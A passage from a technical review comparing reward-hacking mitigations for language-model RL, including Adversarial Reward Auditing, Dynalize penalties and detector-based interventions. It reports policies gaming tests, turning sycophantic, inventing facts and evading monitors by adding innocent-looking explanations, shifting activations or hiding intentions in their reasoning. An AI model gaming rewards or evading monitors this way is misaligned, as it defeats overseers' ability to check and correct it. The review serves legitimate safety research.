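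The Hacker also trains against a target Auditor, whose parameters are a running average of the real Auditor's, rather than against the newest version. After each update, the target keeps 99.5% of its old parameters and takes 0.5% from the new ones, so an old version's influence halves after about 138 updates. This slows changes in the Hacker's reward and makes the Hacker less likely to adapt to temporary quirks of the Auditor. The evidence for this component is thinner. Beigi and colleagues did not test training without a target Auditor, and a faster-moving target, which kept 99% of its old parameters, lowered the AUC only to 0.80.

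### Reward gating in Stage 2

Stage 2 discards the Hacker and freezes the Auditor. A new policy starts from the supervised fine-tuned model and trains by PPO, with a KL penalty, on the gated reward

R_gated = R · A^γ

The exponent γ sets how much a low A reduces the reward. Beigi and colleagues set it to 2 for sycophancy and length bias and 3 for code gaming.

The revised version of their paper gives average scores for genuine responses and exploits that the reward model rated about equally. Genuine responses had a mean reward of 0.91 and a mean A of 0.89. Exploits had a mean reward of 0.89 and a mean A of 0.21. Putting these averages into the formula gives:

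| γ | Genuine response | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gating) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.01 |

With γ at 2, gating widens a reward gap of 0.02 to 0.68. The KL penalty in Stage 2 has a β of 0.05. In the exact solution of the training objective, the reward gap would therefore multiply the odds of the genuine response against the exploit by about 1.5 without gating and by about 800,000 with it. Real training stops well short of that solution, but the comparison shows how much gating changes the incentive.

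The figures in the table are approximations, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. The average of A² is at least as large as the square of the average A, so a few exploits with a high A can raise the reward that exploits keep. Under the approximation, genuine responses keep 79% of their reward and exploits keep 4%, which is close to the values of about 79% to 82% and 5% to 6% that Beigi and colleagues measured.

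Averages also hide the exploits that matter most in training. An exploit with a reward of 1.0 and an A of 0.85 has a gated reward of 0.72, the same as the average genuine response in the table, so training would not favour the genuine response over the exploit. Whether gating works therefore depends less on how well the Auditor detects typical exploits than on whether the policy can find the ones it misses.

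Multiplying the reward has an advantage over subtracting a penalty, as *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) shows for responses that grow longer during RL. With a separate reward for brevity, policies could gain by being brief whether or not they did the task well, and task performance declined at every weight tried. Multiplying the task reward by a factor that decreased with length avoided this collapse. The same reasoning applies to the Auditor. An empty but inoffensive response might get an A close to 1, which an additive bonus would reward directly. Multiplication would leave that response with only its own low reward.

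### The zero point of the reward

Multiplication suppresses exploits only if rewards are positive. Li and colleagues point out that a multiplier's effect on the final reward is proportional to the reward, and their analysis assumes rewards between 0 and 1. A negative reward reverses the effect. If an exploit has a reward of −1 and an A of 0.2, gating with γ at 2 raises its reward to −0.04.

The scores from a reward model trained in the usual way can be negative. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the Bradley-Terry model's predictions unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Some RL pipelines then rescale the scores to a standard normal distribution for stability, as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, so about half of the rescaled scores would be negative.

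The problem also affects exploits with positive rewards. Suppose an exploit scores +2 on such a scale and has an A of 0.21, while a slightly below-average honest response scores −0.5 and has an A of 0.89. With γ at 2, the exploit's gated reward is 0.09 and the honest response's is −0.40. Training still favours the exploit, even though gating has removed almost all of its reward, because moving a reward towards zero is a punishment only if zero is near the bottom of the scale.

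A positive offset can also distort training. Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best when there is no gating, but with gating it adds 10 · A^γ, which is a large bonus when A is high. The policy would then gain more from raising the Auditor's score, A, than from earning proxy reward.

Beigi and colleagues do not state how they scaled their rewards. Their comparison of genuine responses and exploits used only responses with rewards above 0.85, and both means were near 0.9, which suggests a range from 0 to 1. If so, the condition holds in their experiments, but anyone applying the method to another reward model would need to make sure it holds there too. One way is to subtract a reference response's score from the response's score and apply the logistic function, as in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025). The result is always between 0 and 1 and can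 be read as the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference.

### Why the Hacker does not train on the gated reward

Since the gated reward is what the Stage 2 policy will optimise, it might seem the natural objective for the Hacker as well. Beigi and colleagues tested this, along with an additive objective that subtracts λ(1 − A) from the reward:

| Hacker's objective | Verified exploit yield | Final hacking rate |
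|---|---|---|
| R + λ log A | 0.71 | 36.4% |
| R − λ(1 − A) | 0.63 | 37.6% |
| R · A^γ | 0.44 | 39.8% |

The paper does not define verified exploit yield, but it is presumably the share of the Hacker's responses that some further check confirmed as exploits. The final hacking rate is the policy's rate after Stage 2. It changed much less than the yield, so an Auditor trained against a weaker Hacker was still useful.

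Their explanation is that a genuinely good response has a high reward and a high A, so the gated reward draws the Hacker towards ordinary good behaviour. This is true, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same response also does well under the logarithmic objective. Four made-up responses show where the objectives differ, with λ at 0.5 and γ at 2:

| Response | R | A | R + λ log A | R − λ(1 − A) | R · A^γ |
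|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Obvious exploit | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| Partly disguised exploit | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| Well-disguised exploit | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

Under the logarithmic objective, the well-disguised exploit scores clearly highest of the four. Under the gated reward, it scores slightly below the honest answer, so a Hacker that already answers honestly gains nothing by switching to it. Moving from the obvious exploit to the partly disguised one adds 0.55 under the logarithmic objective, 0.10 under the additive one and 0.08 under the gated reward. The logarithmic objective therefore gives the Hacker the most guidance just where the Auditor has begun to detect it. This fits the researchers' observation that the logarithm applies stronger pressure near the Auditor's decision boundary.

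The difference between the two objectives also matters for the decision to freeze the Auditor in Stage 2. Beigi and colleagues argue that an Auditor trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it will withstand the milder pressure of ordinary policy training. In some respects, however, that pressure is stronger. To raise A from 0.8 to 0.9, the Hacker would give up about 0.06 of proxy reward, while a Stage 2 policy with a reward of 0.9 would give up about 0.19. The policy's KL penalty is also half the Hacker's, and the Auditor is no longer updated when it makes mistakes. The policy can score well by giving honest answers, as the designers intend, but it has just as much incentive to use any exploit that the Auditor rates as genuine.

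## Adversarial Reward Auditing: results and the exploits that remain

Beigi and colleagues tested ARA on Llama-2-7B in the first version of their paper, and on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, in the revised version. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

Each task has one measure of exploitation and one of usefulness, which helps to identify policies that avoid exploits only because they learned little. For sycophancy, Beigi and colleagues measure how often the model gives in and score helpfulness separately. For length bias, they measure average response length and ROUGE-L score, which reflects how much of a reference text's wording the response reproduces in the same order. For code gaming, the policy sees some of the test cases, and GPT-4 classifies each solution as a real attempt or an exploit. The measure of usefulness is Pass@1, the share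 of problems the policy solves on its first attempt, judged by tests it never sees.

### How much exploitation ARA removed

The exploit rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| PPO with a retrained reward model | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 18.4% |

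ARA removed almost all of the sycophancy that PPO had added. The model still gave up a correct answer in over a third of cases, as it had before RL. Code gaming fell by two-thirds compared with PPO but remained nearly five times as common as in the starting model. ARA also did better than either method that changes the reward model. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues likewise found that retraining a reward model on known exploits did not stop reward hacking (*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, 2026).

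The earlier results for Llama-2-7B show a similar pattern and include more baselines. ODIN uses two reward heads to separate length from quality, and InfoRM is meant to remove irrelevant features from the reward model. The ensemble baseline averages several reward models, and the filtering baseline discards responses with unusually high rewards.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | ROUGE-L | Code gaming | Pass@1 |
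|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36.2% | 41.3 | 148 | 21.4 | 4.2% | 28.5% |
| PPO | 72.4% | 76.8 | 347 | 23.1 | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 58.3% | 68.2 | 268 | 22.8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| ODIN | 51.6% | 63.4 | 195 | 23.4 | 42.1% | 33.5% |
| InfoRM | 47.2% | 62.1 | 208 | 23.2 | 39.8% | 33.1% |
| Ensemble | 52.8% | 64.6 | 224 | 23.0 | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| Filtering | 55.1% | 50.3 | 241 | 22.6 | 46.7% | 32.4% |
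| ARA | 38.4% | 77.2 | 162 | 24.1 | 19.6% | 35.8% |

ARA's policies improved on the starting model in all three measures of usefulness, so they did not avoid exploits by learning little. The other methods all reduced sycophancy, but they scored 9 to 27 points below PPO on helpfulness, so part of their apparent success may come from weaker training. ARA scored only 0.4 points above PPO on helpfulness and 1.6 points above it on Pass@1, and three seeds are few for judging differences that small.

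The code-gaming rate, unlike Pass@1, depends on GPT-4's judgement. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous reward hacking in programming tasks, and that held-out tests added little. But when Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate responses from 0 (probably an exploit) to 1 (probably genuine), it gave known exploits an average of 0.34 and genuine responses 0.78. GPT-4 may therefore miss some of the subtler exploits, and the true gaming rates could be higher than those in the tables.

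### Why code gaming persists

The Auditor was most accurate on code, which counts against poor detection as the explanation. Its AUC was 0.84 for code gaming, 0.82 for sycophancy and 0.79 for length bias. Even at 0.84, the Auditor ranks the exploit above the genuine response in 16% of pairs. A larger Auditor would probably not help much, because performance on code levelled off at 50 million parameters, the size that Beigi and colleagues used, and going to 85 million added less than 2%.

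The Auditor's average scores suggest much better detection than its AUC does. Exploits had a mean A of 0.21 and kept 5% to 6% of their reward. If γ was 2, their scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.1. Genuine responses averaged 0.89, so the Auditor should have scored the genuine response above the exploit in almost every pair, yet its AUC averaged 0.82. The averages most likely come from already known, high-reward exploits, while the AUC comes from a harder mix of responses. If so, the AUC is the better guide to how many undetected exploits a policy could find.

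Another explanation is that the policy has a better alternative to exploiting in some tasks than in others. When a user disputes a correct answer, the policy can do well by keeping it, but on a programming problem it cannot solve, the alternative is an honest failure. The Llama-2-7B results suggest that this difference matters. Assuming that gamed solutions fail the hidden tests, the starting model made an honest but unsuccessful attempt at about 67% of the problems. After PPO, that share was below 5%, so the policy was exploiting almost every problem it could not solve. With ARA, the share was about 45%.

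Reward gating lowers an exploit's reward, but not below the reward for an honest failure. Suppose an exploit has a reward of 1 and an honest failure has a reward of 0. With γ = 3, a typical exploit keeps almost none of its reward, but one that the Auditor rates as likely to be genuine as not (A = 0.5) keeps 0.125. In the exact solution of the training objective with β = 0.05, this multiplies the exploit's odds against the honest failure by about 12, so the exploit could still become much more common.

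*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) analyses a similar problem in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. In its programming task, a solution that passes a weak test earns 3.5, and one that fails earns 0.5. If a group of 16 responses contains four exploits and 12 honest failures, and a detector cuts the reward for each exploit to 1.0, the group average is 0.625. The exploits are still above average, so training still makes them more likely. If they earn 0.5, training favours neither exploits nor failures. If they earn −2.5, training discourages them as strongly as it would have encouraged them without a detector.

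The experiments supported this analysis. Li and colleagues checked every passing solution with a reliable test and gave exploits the same reward as failures. Late in training, exploits still made up 21%, 1% and 8% of responses in the three runs. When exploits received the reward of −2.5 instead, they disappeared. These numbers do not apply directly to ARA, because it uses PPO, which compares a response with an estimate of the expected reward instead of with a group of responses. But ARA's multiplier cannot make a positive reward negative either.

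In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) provide more evidence that difficulty matters. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could define its own test function and so pass without solving the problem. Without a detector, all ten runs on the hardest set of problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set. When hacking occurred on the easiest set, it began about 70 steps later.

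The reward scheme gives a compiling solution 0.5, adds 3 if it passes the tests, and subtracts 3 if the detector flags it. If the detector is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 on average if the model solves 35% of the problems and the detector wrongly flags a tenth of its attempts. With the same detector, an exploit earns more than an honest attempt whenever the model solves fewer than 20% of the problems.

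A larger γ would reduce the reward for exploits, but also for good responses. Beigi and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8. Usefulness was highest at 2 for sycophancy and length bias and at 3 for code gaming, and stronger gating reduced it. With γ at 8, a good response with an A of 0.95 keeps 66% of its reward, while one with an A of 0.8 keeps only 17%. The policy would then learn mainly to raise the Auditor's score, even where the difference between 0.95 and 0.8 has nothing to do with exploitation.

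### Transfer between tasks

Beigi and colleagues also trained the Hacker on one task and measured exploitation on all three:

| Exploit measured | Starting model | Hacker trained on sycophancy | Hacker trained on length bias | Hacker trained on code gaming | Hacker trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 36.2% | 72.4% | 41.8% | 58.7% | 68.9% |
| Length bias | 8.1% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 31.4% | 78.1% |
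| Code gaming | 4.2% | 28.3% | 22.6% | 61.3% | 59.7% |

Training only on code gaming raised sycophancy by 22.5 points, although the Hacker received no reward for sycophancy. Training only on sycophancy made code gaming almost seven times as common. Beigi and colleagues interpret this as the model learning a general tendency to seek reward. That may be right, but RL on code could also have made the model worse at defending its answers for unrelated reasons. Training another policy on programming problems that have no loophole would help separate the two explanations.

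They also claim that training the Hacker on all three tasks together produces more exploitation than training it on any single task. Their figures support this only for length bias. Sycophancy and code gaming were slightly lower than when the Hacker trained on each alone.

Detection transferred less well than exploitation. The Auditor's AUC on each task was:

| Exploit to detect | Auditor trained on sycophancy | Auditor trained on length bias | Auditor trained on code gaming |
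|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Length bias | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Code gaming | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 |

An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected length bias almost as well as one trained on length bias. In a two-dimensional map of the reward model's activations, these two kinds of exploit occupied nearly the same region, while code gaming formed a separate cluster. Detection transferred poorly between code and the other tasks, with AUCs of 0.55 to 0.62, not far above chance. Auditing only one task is therefore risky, because training on that task can encourage exploits on others that the Auditor would detect poorly.

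Auditors trained on other tasks contributed little or nothing to reducing code gaming in the final policy, unless the baseline with only a KL penalty used a much stronger penalty than Stage 2. Gating with the sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming from PPO's 61.3% to 48.2%, and the length-bias Auditor reduced it to 51.6%. Beigi and colleagues describe this transfer as weaker but still meaningful. However, Stage 2 also includes a KL penalty, and PPO with a KL penalty and no Auditor had a gaming rate of 48.5%. The code Auditor may have helped slightly against sycophancy, reducing it to 54.8%, compared with 58.3% for the KL penalty alone.

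A single Auditor trained on all three tasks did nearly as well as the specialised ones, with 39.2% sycophancy, an average length of 165 tokens and 21.4% code gaming. Beigi and colleagues conclude that code gaming probably needs its own training data. A designer would therefore have to know in advance which kinds of task to include.

### Whether a frozen Auditor is enough

The training settings give mixed support to the idea that ordinary training puts less pressure on the Auditor than the Hacker did. The final policy's learning rate is half the Hacker's (5 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 10⁻⁶), so each update changes it less. But its KL penalty is weaker, which lets it eventually move further towards an exploit. The lower learning rate slows that movement without changing where it would end, so it protects the Auditor only if training stops early enough. In the exact solution, a reward advantage of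 0.2 multiplies an exploit's odds by about 7 with the Hacker's β of 0.1 and by about 55 with the final policy's β of 0.05.

The final exploit rates are also a test of the frozen Auditor, which did worst on code gaming. They do not show whether the policy found new ways past the Auditor or kept using exploits that the Auditor had always missed. Comparing the Auditor's AUC on the policy's responses early and late in Stage 2 would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

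Wong and colleagues made similar comparisons with two other detectors, a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's activations) and a language model judge that reads the response. Each penalised the policy when it detected an exploit. The detectors were accurate before training, but most runs still ended in reward hacking. Simulated detectors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did as well or better, because their errors were random and gave the policy no pattern to exploit. This fits ARA's results, where the task with the highest AUC had the most exploitation left.

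The policies got past the two detectors in different ways. Against the judge, they surrounded exploits with innocent-looking explanations and printed test results. The share of exploits with an explanation after the code, for example, rose from 5% to 29%. The judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. So a policy that learns to deceive the Auditor might also deceive GPT-4, which would make ARA's measured gaming rate too low.

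The policies trained against the probe first found exploits that it already missed. They learned to change their internal activations to hide hacking from the probe only after hacking had become dominant. ARA offers some protection from this second kind of evasion because its Auditor uses the activations of a frozen reward model, which the policy can affect only through the text it writes. The policy may still find text that the Auditor misclassifies, and in the probe experiments, exploits that the probe already missed were enough for hacking to take hold.

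Some evidence also supports ARA's use of a Hacker. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on exploits from three earlier runs in the same environment. This probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. In the new runs, however, the policies were still learning to evade detection, with their activations shifting in ways that lowered the probe's scores about as much as with the original probe.

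*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), a study of online influence campaigns, tested frozen detectors more directly by training fresh agents to evade them. In the worst case, a detector trained without adapting opponents missed 81% of the evasive behaviour, one trained alongside a single kind of agent missed 64%, and the best one, trained with the study's full method, missed 23%. The single-opponent detector missed only 31% when the new agents started in the same way as its training opponents. In ARA, the Hacker and the final policy start from the same model, so the 31% figure may be the closer comparison. But content generation and social media behaviour are very different tasks, so the result is only suggestive.

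*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a detector can withstand training. The team trained a detector on the activations of a coding agent based on Qwen3-8B, using 173,561 labelled attempts at programming problems. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The agent still produced honest, correct solutions, and the detector remained accurate as the agent changed.

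Several differences could explain why this worked better than ARA did on code. Jiang and colleagues imposed penalties instead of shrinking a positive reward. Their most accurate detector, which also used features of the finished code, had an AUC of 0.997. The exploits were also less varied, and where the agent could edit the tests, 98% of the labelled shortcuts involved editing them.

How exploits are labelled may also matter. Jiang and colleagues labelled attempted shortcuts as exploits even when they failed. When they trained detectors only on successful exploits in the same setting, the AUC for recognising attempts was between 0.13 and 0.65. ARA's Auditor learns only from successes, because a Hacker response must outscore the preferred one for its S score to rise above zero. A policy could therefore practise an exploit that does not yet work without the Auditor having learned to recognise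 it.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) objects more generally to including detectors in the reward, because a detector that affects the reward becomes part of what the policy optimises, and the policy can exploit its errors like any others. One response is to update the detector as the policy changes, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that this may not be enough, because the detector and policy could settle into a form of reward hacking that the detector no longer recognises.

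## Adding penalties while training runs

Adversarial Reward Auditing freezes its Auditor before the final policy starts training, so the Auditor cannot learn from any new exploits this policy finds. Dynalize, a method from Baldo and colleagues, keeps looking for exploits throughout training. It leaves the reward model unchanged but subtracts a penalty whenever a response shows a known exploit. A language model writes new penalties as the policy changes.

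They tested Dynalize on two tasks whose answers no program can check. In clinical counselling, the policy writes the counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model predicts which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. In creative writing, the policy writes a short story, and the reward model predicts which story readers would prefer.

### How Dynalize finds and penalises exploits

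The policy trains with a form of GRPO, on 32 prompts per step with 16 responses to each. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer receives 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward model scores, the penalties already in force, and whether each response scored above or below the average for its prompt. The proposer looks for flaws in the above-average responses, since training already discourages the others.

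It gives each flaw a short title and a description that another model can check against a single response. One counselling penalty, for example, covers any reply that asks two or more distinct questions in one turn. The proposer must find the flaw in responses to at least two prompts, and a second pass discards any candidate that overlaps with an existing penalty. Each round adds at most one penalty. A smaller language model, the judge, then checks every response against the whole list, and the reward becomes

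R(x, y) − 0.5 · n(x, y)

Here R is the reward model's score and n is the number of penalties the response triggers. Dynalize drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

Suppose a reply with two questions scores 1.4 and a similar reply with one question scores 1.2. A penalty of 0.5 lowers the first score to 0.9, so training favours the reply with one question. But if the second question had added 0.7 instead of 0.2, the reply with two questions would still score higher after the penalty. Unlike reward gating, subtracting a penalty works wherever the reward's zero point lies, because GRPO uses only the differences between the rewards for responses to the same prompt.

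Comparing each response's reward with the average also creates a weakness. If all 16 responses to a prompt trigger a penalty of 0.5, the average falls by 0.5 too, and the penalty has no effect. If 15 of them trigger it, the remaining one gains about 0.47 relative to the average. The penalty therefore has to be added while the policy still sometimes avoids the exploit.

The penalty can't arrive very early, though. If an exploit appears in 1% of responses, spread evenly across prompts, a sample of 32 will include it for at least two prompts only about 4% of the time. At 10% of responses, the chance is about 84%. Even a proposer that recognised every exploit it saw would therefore often miss one until it had begun to spread. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize cannot prevent an exploit before it appears in the policy's responses.

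### Single-turn results

To measure quality independently of the reward model, Baldo and colleagues used two external benchmarks. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. For stories, they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which gives scores up to 100. Training lasted 200 steps:

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Average, steps 150–200 | Score at step 200 | Reward model's score, steps 150–200 |
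|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the MindEval score rose to 3.69 and then fell by 0.32 points, while the reward model's score kept climbing. With penalties, the MindEval score peaked higher and fell by only 0.12 points. Its average late in training was still above the best score without penalties, so stopping the ordinary run early would not have done as well. The policies trained with penalties also reached higher quality on both benchmarks, so they did not avoid exploits by learning little.

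The same model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patient and rated the conversations, so the late advantage of penalties could reflect a quirk in its ratings. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. The advantage was 0.46 and 0.64 points in those ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. Such a quirk is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage, but the comparison is still based on only one counselling run of each kind.

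About half of the MindEval gain came from one criterion, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The late average on this criterion was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them. Clinical accuracy and competence improved much less, from 3.54 to 3.73. This fits the penalties, most of which concern the counsellor's phrasing.

### Exploits that survive the penalties

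Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and by the end of training nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it.

Baldo and colleagues then checked both final counselling policies against all 20 penalties that Dynalize had found. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties triggered at least one, and the average reply triggered more than four. For the policy trained with penalties, the average was below two, which is still far from zero.

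Rarer exploits disappeared within a few steps, but three of the most common survived at low rates until the end. The policy told patients what they had realised before the patients said it, asked several questions at once, and opened with conversational filler. Either these habits sometimes added more reward than the 0.5 penalty took away, or the judge sometimes missed them.

Some exploits seem to have kept coming back. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient did not ask for, such as how a breathing exercise affects the nervous system. The proposer added them at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. The policy may have kept finding variants that the earlier penalties did not cover, or the check for overlap may have been too lenient, in which case a single unrequested explanation could lower a reply's score by up to 2.5 points. In creative writing, a penalty for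 excessive length was introduced at step 25 and had to be restored at step 45, so dropping a penalty once an exploit disappears can be premature.

Penalties can also fall on harmless behaviour. Baldo and colleagues note that beginning a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when the policy does it in most replies. But the judge is given only one reply and the conversation before it, with no information about how often the policy does the same thing elsewhere, so it has to penalise an occasional "Okay" as heavily as a constant one.

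The judge uses the most compute. A run of 200 steps with 512 responses per step requires about 102,000 checks by a model the same size as the policy. The proposer runs at most 40 times, so Baldo and colleagues could use a much larger model for it. They argue that the method still takes less compute than retraining the reward model and starting again.

### Multi-turn training and a retrained reward model

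Longer conversations might have reduced the problem without any penalties, because a reward model given four replies in a row that begin with "Okay" could score the later ones lower. To test this, Baldo and colleagues had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and used the average score of the replies as the reward.

Adding penalties while training ran gave similar results to the earlier experiment. With the reward model alone, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, but with penalties the MindEval score stayed high. The proposer found some of the same exploits, including stacked questions and questions that made the patient choose between set options.

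The multi-turn version penalises each kind of exploit once per conversation, however many replies contain it, so a policy that has used an exploit once can repeat it with no further penalty. If the exploit adds 0.4 to a reply's score, using it in all four replies raises the average by 0.4, but the penalty subtracts 0.5, so the policy's score still falls. If it adds 0.6, the policy gains only by using it in all four replies, so the scoring rewards the repetition that the penalties are supposed to stop.

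Retraining the reward model did not stop the hacking either. Baldo and colleagues made about 15,000 new preference pairs and added them to about 30,000 original examples. Each new pair contained a high-scoring reply that triggered no penalties and a reply to the same prompt that triggered at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out preferences (78.6% compared with 78.5%), and the policy hacked it too.

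Most exploits of the new reward model were different. One was a reply of a word or two, such as "Night.", that ended the conversation without warmth. Many of the original penalties had targeted excessive length, so the retraining may have overcorrected. But stacked questions appeared again, even though the new data included examples of them. Adding penalties during training again gave better results than using the new reward model alone.

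### How strong the penalties should be

Baldo and colleagues used a penalty of 0.5 for both tasks, though the tasks' reward models score on very different scales. Wong and colleagues varied the penalty's strength in their programming environment, setting the maximum penalty to 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. Weak penalties did not reduce reward hacking. Across their settings, models hacked less when the penalty made up a larger part of the reward early in training (a correlation of −0.65).

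Very strong penalties caused a different failure, in which the model ended up producing almost only incorrect programs. This happened in 40% of runs when the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures, as they do any run whose share of correct solutions falls below half that of the starting model.

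They also tried discarding flagged responses instead of penalising them. This puts less pressure on the policy to satisfy the detector, but exploits that the detector misses still earn full reward. Some runs in the programming task ended in reward hacking anyway.

Wong and colleagues got better results in two other tasks after making the detectors flag more responses, replacing hard problems with easier ones, and either using a more capable judge or discarding responses flagged by a probe. In medical chat, the policy became sycophantic even though agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis received a reward of only 0.5, compared with 1.0 for a correct answer. The improved judge lowered sycophancy by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved probe did almost as well but reduced performance by 1.2 points.

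In the third task, writing biographies, the policy invented facts because the reward favoured detail. A basic judge did not help, but the improved one fully suppressed the behaviour, cutting its rate by 86.2 percentage points. The probe cut the rate by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of exploits in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during RL. Wong and colleagues conclude that no single method removed reward hacking everywhere without harming performance, and that detectors cannot replace careful design of the training environment.

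### Effects beyond the training task

Acting early also matters because reward hacking can change how a model behaves in other situations. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more generally, which is called emergent misalignment. A late penalty may stop the original exploit without undoing these wider changes. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues primed their models to hack, and Wong and colleagues caution that such priming may affect how well results transfer to other environments.

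Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, replicated the Anthropic work with open models. They told the models about weaknesses in a coding environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these. The models still learned to exploit the weaknesses during RL. An instruction in the prompt does not change which behaviour is rewarded, and in these runs the reward influenced the models more than the instruction did.

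Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can check it for signs of cheating. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising what the monitor flags can teach a model to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought during RL.

The policy has not always held. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which some automated graders had access to the chain of thought. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates during training, as well as before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

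Hiding the reasoning from graders does not isolate it from the reward. In Baldo and colleagues' creative writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning traces that named the online forum behind the prompts rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the stories. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs and found that the model trained with a KL penalty hacked and gave reasoning that did not match its output, but the other model's reasoning was faithful. Two runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it honest.

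### What updating the reward can and cannot change

The earlier objection to including detectors in the reward also applies to penalties, because a reward model combined with a monitor is still an imperfect reward function. A better monitor makes exploits harder to find, but a more capable policy can search further, and longer tasks offer more possible exploits.

The policy can also try as many responses as training allows and get a score for each, while the reward model and monitor depend on much less evidence about what people want. When it is unclear whether a response is an exploit, training the reward model and monitor against the policy cannot resolve this, because someone still has to decide what the right answer is.

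This objection also applies to Dynalize. At any step, its reward is a fixed reward model's score minus a fixed list of penalties, and the policy can exploit whatever the list leaves out. The proposer added its last counselling penalty at step 187 of 200, so more exploits may have remained.

Updating can still help despite this objection. Many exploits are easy to recognise. A language model can tell that a counsellor has asked four questions at once, even if the reward model doesn't mark the reply down for it. Dynalize adds a penalty for the exploit within a few steps, before it becomes dominant. The reward doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it is higher for honest work than for the exploits that the policy is likely to find during training. Over 200 steps, Dynalize came close enough to meeting that condition to improve quality and prevent most of the later decline. Those runs don't show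 whether it would keep up with a stronger policy or over a much longer run.

Repairing the environment can remove an exploit before the policy learns it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines include using AI agents to find and repair flawed training environments that a model could exploit for high scores. Such repairs also depend on a person or model recognising the flaw.

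Exploits are hardest to recognise when they consist of several actions that each look reasonable. Dynalize requires every penalty to describe a flaw that the judge can identify from one reply and the conversation before it. That works for stacked questions, but it would work much less well for a counsellor who steered a patient over several sessions towards giving higher ratings, if every reply seemed kind and sensible. The proposer would have no single flawed reply to describe, and the later reward would still reinforce the earlier steps.

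## Myopic optimisation in a coding task where the agent writes its own tests

MONA is designed to prevent multi-step exploits, such as the counsellor gradually steering a patient. Farquhar and colleagues published the method in January 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, later that year.

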